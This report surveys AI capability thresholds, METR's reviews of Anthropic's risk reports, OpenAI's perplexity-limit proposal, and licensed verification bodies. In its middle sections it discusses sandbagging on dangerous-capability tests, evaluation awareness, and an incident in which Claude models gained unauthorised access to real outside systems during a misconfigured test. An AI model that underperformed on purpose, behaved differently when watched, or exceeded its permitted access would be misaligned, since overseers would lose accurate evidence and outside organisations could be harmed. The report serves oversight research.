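Capability thresholds are levels of ability at which a developer has said its AI model needs further safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. They then test models for those abilities. In one type of test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model, and assessors measure how much the model raises their success rate.

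OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached its third version in February 2026. All three have a threshold for models that speed up AI research itself:

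| Framework | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level (2025) | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or for several months produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, first acceleration level (2025) | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Anthropic (2026) | Progress is twice as fast as it was without AI assistance |

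If AI tripled the pace of research, it would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up. Google doesn't specify a figure, so its staff would have to decide whether a tripling was "substantial".

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Developers watch AI's ability to speed up AI research because AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can supervise it. Anthropic updated its threshold for this ability in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the report, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". No instrument measures this, so someone has to estimate how fast research would go without AI and compare that with the current pace.

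The most direct test is to give a model research tasks and score the results. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic's best tests of this kind have saturated, meaning models' scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. The company also tracked its models' general capabilities over time and found that growth was speeding up but, by its own measure, had not doubled. It rated the risk as low.

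METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

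METR also estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had apparently passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

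The range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether the rate of progress has doubled. The answer also depends on how much of the increase is due to AI and what baseline is used. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate by a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold. But researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with unassisted research would give a higher factor. Mowshowitz adds that including recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who saw only the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate had not changed.

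A reactor engineer would allow for such uncertainty by setting the alarm early. The top of METR's range is 1.5 times its central estimate, so to be reasonably sure of acting before the true factor reached 2, Anthropic would have to respond to an estimate of about 1.3 (2 / 1.5). Anthropic's own published estimate, about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, was at least 1.5. Anthropic may have meant an early warning threshold to include some margin, but that would make it even more important to notice when a model crosses it.

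Crossing the threshold would not stop development automatically. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic is to publish risk reports every three to six months and maintain a safety roadmap, and its senior executives and board can veto major advances in capability. The third version dropped an earlier promise to slow or stop development if the company could not give enough assurance of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By contrast, the operator of an American nuclear reactor must shut it down if it exceeds a safety limit.

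Safeguards already in place also need checking. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. As a result, it gave a worse rating to the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

### Why a failed test proves little

A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a model may also fail because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 commentary on that model's release, raised this problem because the British government's testers seemed to have had only shallow access to the model. Users have more time than testers and can apply techniques invented later, so they may find an ability that the testers missed.

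Developers have tried to set upper bounds on a model's ability by testing it on easier tasks. If a model can't do the simple parts of a job, it presumably can't do the whole job. This argument works only while models still fail the simple parts. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all justify releases partly by such bounds, and warns that the tests needed to support them are running out.

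MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93 percent without cheating. Two models near that ceiling can differ greatly in ability and still get almost the same score.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's check for this in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities and had a model grade them for signs of sandbagging or refusal. Even if all 1,000 were clean, sandbagging could still occur in up to about 0.3 percent of transcripts, by the rule of three. That bound assumes the grader recognises sandbagging, but two models can share blind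 spots. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning, but Mowshowitz doubts that this will stay true as models improve.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently than they would in use. Anthropic lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limitations of its risk report, and it makes good results hard to interpret. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the company's automated misalignment scores for four recent models. They range from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, and a lower score means less bad behaviour. The larger models may have scored lower because they behave better or because they are better at noticing a test.

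Testers can be wrong about how their own test is set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by the same partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

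Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company discovered that set, and the fourth incident, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The incidents are hard to interpret as evidence of how the models behave in use, because the testers had told the models that the targets were not real.

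### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that doesn't depend on testing particular abilities. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ:

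log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The log-perplexity is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.2, so the uncertainty is about the same as if each token had been one of three equally likely options. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.2.

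OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki makes the proposal, gives values for the company's own models, measured on its internal code. The perplexities in this table assume natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Reason productively step by step |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
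| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He argues that benchmarks become obsolete within a few years, while perplexity has remained informative since the first GPT models. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could discover improvements in pretraining faster than safety research could keep up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

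A first limit would be hard to derive. Reactor engineers calculate a setpoint from an analytical limit, but no one knows the perplexity at which a dangerous ability will appear. Pachocki himself says it was not clear in advance which abilities would come with which perplexity values. Developers could still agree on a number, but it would reflect how much further they were willing to let perplexity fall before checking, and its margin to the point of harm would be unknown.

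Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models improve by trying tasks and receiving rewards. IT之家 reports the figures that he used for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

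| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Capability scores rose from 130 to 140 across three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no difference in loss. These scores are a rough guide. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a step on the Epoch index depends on modelling assumptions, so a gain of 22 points has no fixed meaning. However, the order of the models is enough to support Kaplan's point.

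He also expects that a limit on pretraining alone would have the side effect of pushing laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica adds a second problem from the same exchange: laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

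Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the resulting stock of unused improvements an overhang. If a company later broke the limit, or everyone agreed to relax it, capabilities could jump. They also worry about cheating, because a developer would want its model to appear worse than the limit, which is easy to arrange. For example, a model that never uses the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might struggle to tell whether subtler changes to the data or training method were cheating or ordinary research.

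Even honest developers' figures would be hard to compare, because they divide text into tokens differently. In the four-token example, the natural logarithms add up to −4.6, which gives a log-perplexity of 1.15. If another model divided the same passage into five tokens and assigned it the same overall probability, its log-perplexity would be 0.92, although it had predicted the passage equally well. Mowshowitz mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its method of dividing text into tokens, and that its graph may not correct for this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily supply a common set of test data.

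The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki lists the omission of later training as a weakness of his proposal and wants other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan proposes combining capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, figures on how much AI is speeding up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit even in its current form if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki doesn't say in his post who would judge it.

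Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses that threshold to define a frontier model. A limit on computing can therefore also become obsolete as training methods improve.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's review of the other main part of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment, appeared on 20 October. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after seeing the company's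 comments but did not alter its conclusions.

The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

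METR's reviewers in this check were independent, but they relied on evidence that Anthropic chose. That limits how much METR's agreement adds and makes its criticisms more persuasive. The reason for the agreement will not hold for long either. METR had relied partly on the model's limited abilities in its 2025 review of Claude Opus 4, when it also judged the risk of sabotage to be low. Each new model weakens that argument, and the saturated tests make it harder to tell how strong it still is.

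Anthropic changed the terms in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may redact some information, such as customer data and model design details. Evaluators must not hold shares in the company or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The six now work inside the company they assess, as Boeing's delegates did, but Anthropic doesn't employ them.

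For its November review of automated research, METR had much wider access, including to a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. This review questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the threshold. Redactions remained a problem. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, and METR said the public text lacked some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

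### The UK institute's test of OpenAI's models

Unlike METR in October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the models itself. On 1 December, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models did original security research to succeed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

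The institute said the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as Critical for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The institute's result fits the second description better than the first, because one simulated network can't represent many real ones.

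Some of the conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, which is appropriate for measuring ability but doesn't show what an ordinary user could do. Without the error, the models might have succeeded less often, but it would be surprising if they had never succeeded, given that they succeeded every time in this test.

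An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on this network. Its failure is weaker evidence than the later successes, because better instructions or more attempts might have changed the outcome. Reassuring results can also go out of date quickly. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

### Licensed verification organisations

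Anthropic can still choose METR as its evaluator and set the terms of access. Some legislators and researchers want governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that would judge whether an AI system meets stated requirements. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe how these bodies could work. They all belong to an AI evaluation foundation, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but they also criticise the current plans.

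Under the proposal for independent verification organizations (IVOs), lawmakers decide which risks need outside review, and an IVO only verifies whether a system meets the requirements. Whether a company needs a review depends on how it uses the model. A company that screens job applicants with a model might need one, while a company that drafts emails with the same model might not. Like Khlaaf's proposal for operational design domains, the IVO proposal ties a safety claim to a defined use, whereas capability thresholds apply to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

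A finding would cover one version of a system, with its permitted uses, users, data and connected tools, so a hospital could not rely on a finding made for a bank. If the developer updated the model, an IVO would have to review the finding and reassess the system, which is demanding because models develop quickly. METR's reviews of Anthropic's models of 15 July appeared 14 and 16 weeks later, so a developer that released a new model every three months would have replaced the old one before either review came out. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after release, using records of incidents and real use.

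The IVO would write down its questions, methods and data requirements before testing, and an oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If a company withheld evidence, the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by hiding a weakness. The proposal cites a case in which Michigan's auditor general could not properly audit an unemployment benefits system because the agency depended on an outside developer for data and did not supply what the auditor needed.

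Payment is the hardest part to make independent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could try another agency if one didn't give them a top rating. Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay mandatory fees into a common fund, from which a separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the IVOs. The American board that oversees company auditors collects its fees in a similar way. A voluntary trust would be weaker. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on user content, began with $130 million in an irrevocable trust but still depends on Meta for additional money.

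The proposal would also bar evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their close family hold shares, and would bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. These rules can't remove every shared source of error. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with developers' staff, and people who have worked together tend to worry about the same risks. In the beta-factor model, this raises the share of misses common to evaluators and developers, even when they have no financial ties.

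A more basic objection is that a licence may certify methods that don't work. Kalkar and colleagues admit that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, and that many questions have no validated test. A licence could then give false confidence. They propose introducing requirements in stages and obliging IVOs to say when no reliable method exists. They also cite a survey in which respondents rated IVOs combined with other safeguards at least as highly as IVOs alone.

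They object in turn to plans that cover only the largest developers and catastrophic risks, because most organisations that use AI need evidence about everyday failures. Evaluations of catastrophic risks and of everyday failures could compete for the same scarce evaluators. Checking recruitment software takes different skills from testing whether a model can attack a hardened network, so Kalkar and colleagues would license IVOs for particular kinds of work.

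### State of the law

Several American states passed laws on outside review in 2026, and Congress is considering others. Kalkar and colleagues list the position in October:

| Law or bill | Status | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted, April 2026 | A study of whether IVOs would be useful |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, July 2026 | Compulsory annual audits of catastrophic risk for large frontier developers from 2028 |
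| California SB 813 | Enacted, September 2026 | State designation of IVOs, with no duty on developers to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, September 2026 | Registration of AI auditors by 2029 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced, December 2025 | Voluntary licences for IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models twice a year by federally licensed IVOs |
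| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Compulsory assessments every six months for very large frontier developers |

Connecticut lets companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives them a reason to seek a review, but also to prefer a lenient reviewer. The federal discussion draft would protect independent verification organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and would override some state laws on AI.

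Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Critics told Amodei that this set an enormously high bar for blocking a model. He agreed that the company could have handled the draft better, and pointed out that he had argued in June for giving the government power to block releases.

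Illinois is the only state on the list that requires developers to have an outside audit. Its law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but doesn't name a body to decide who qualifies.
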